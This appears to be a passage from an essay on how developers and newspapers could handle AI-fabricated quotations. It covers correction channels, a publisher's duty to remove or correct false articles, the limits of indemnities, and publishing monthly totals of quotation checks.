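A channel for corrections would put more of the burden on developers, who would have to employ people to review complaints. Politicians could also use it to try to suppress accurate quotations. Volokh suggests that a developer shouldn't have to investigate a genuine dispute over a credible source, but should block a quotation that doesn't appear in any source. Newspapers would need to send the developer the prompt and the answer, because the misquoted person doesn't have them.

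The newspaper should have a similar duty for its own website. Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, notes that American courts haven't settled whether a publisher becomes liable if it learns that an old article is false and leaves it online. On The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues for a duty to remove or correct the article, though not to publish a separate retraction. This duty would place little burden on a small paper, because it would only have to act when the subject of an article complains.

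Indemnities are less promising. They change who pays for a fabrication, but help prevent one only if the party that pays is able to prevent it. *IA générative et démocratie* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council of Europe, describes an industry dominated by a handful of very large companies. A local newspaper is unlikely to persuade one of them to cover its libel bills, and a freelancer, though easier to persuade, could rarely pay.

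A newsroom could publish how many quotations it had checked against their sources and how many had failed. Figures for individual articles might expose confidential sources, but monthly totals would not. An outside auditor could examine a sample to discourage invented figures. The totals would also begin to show how many fabrications editors catch before publication, which almost no newsroom now reports.
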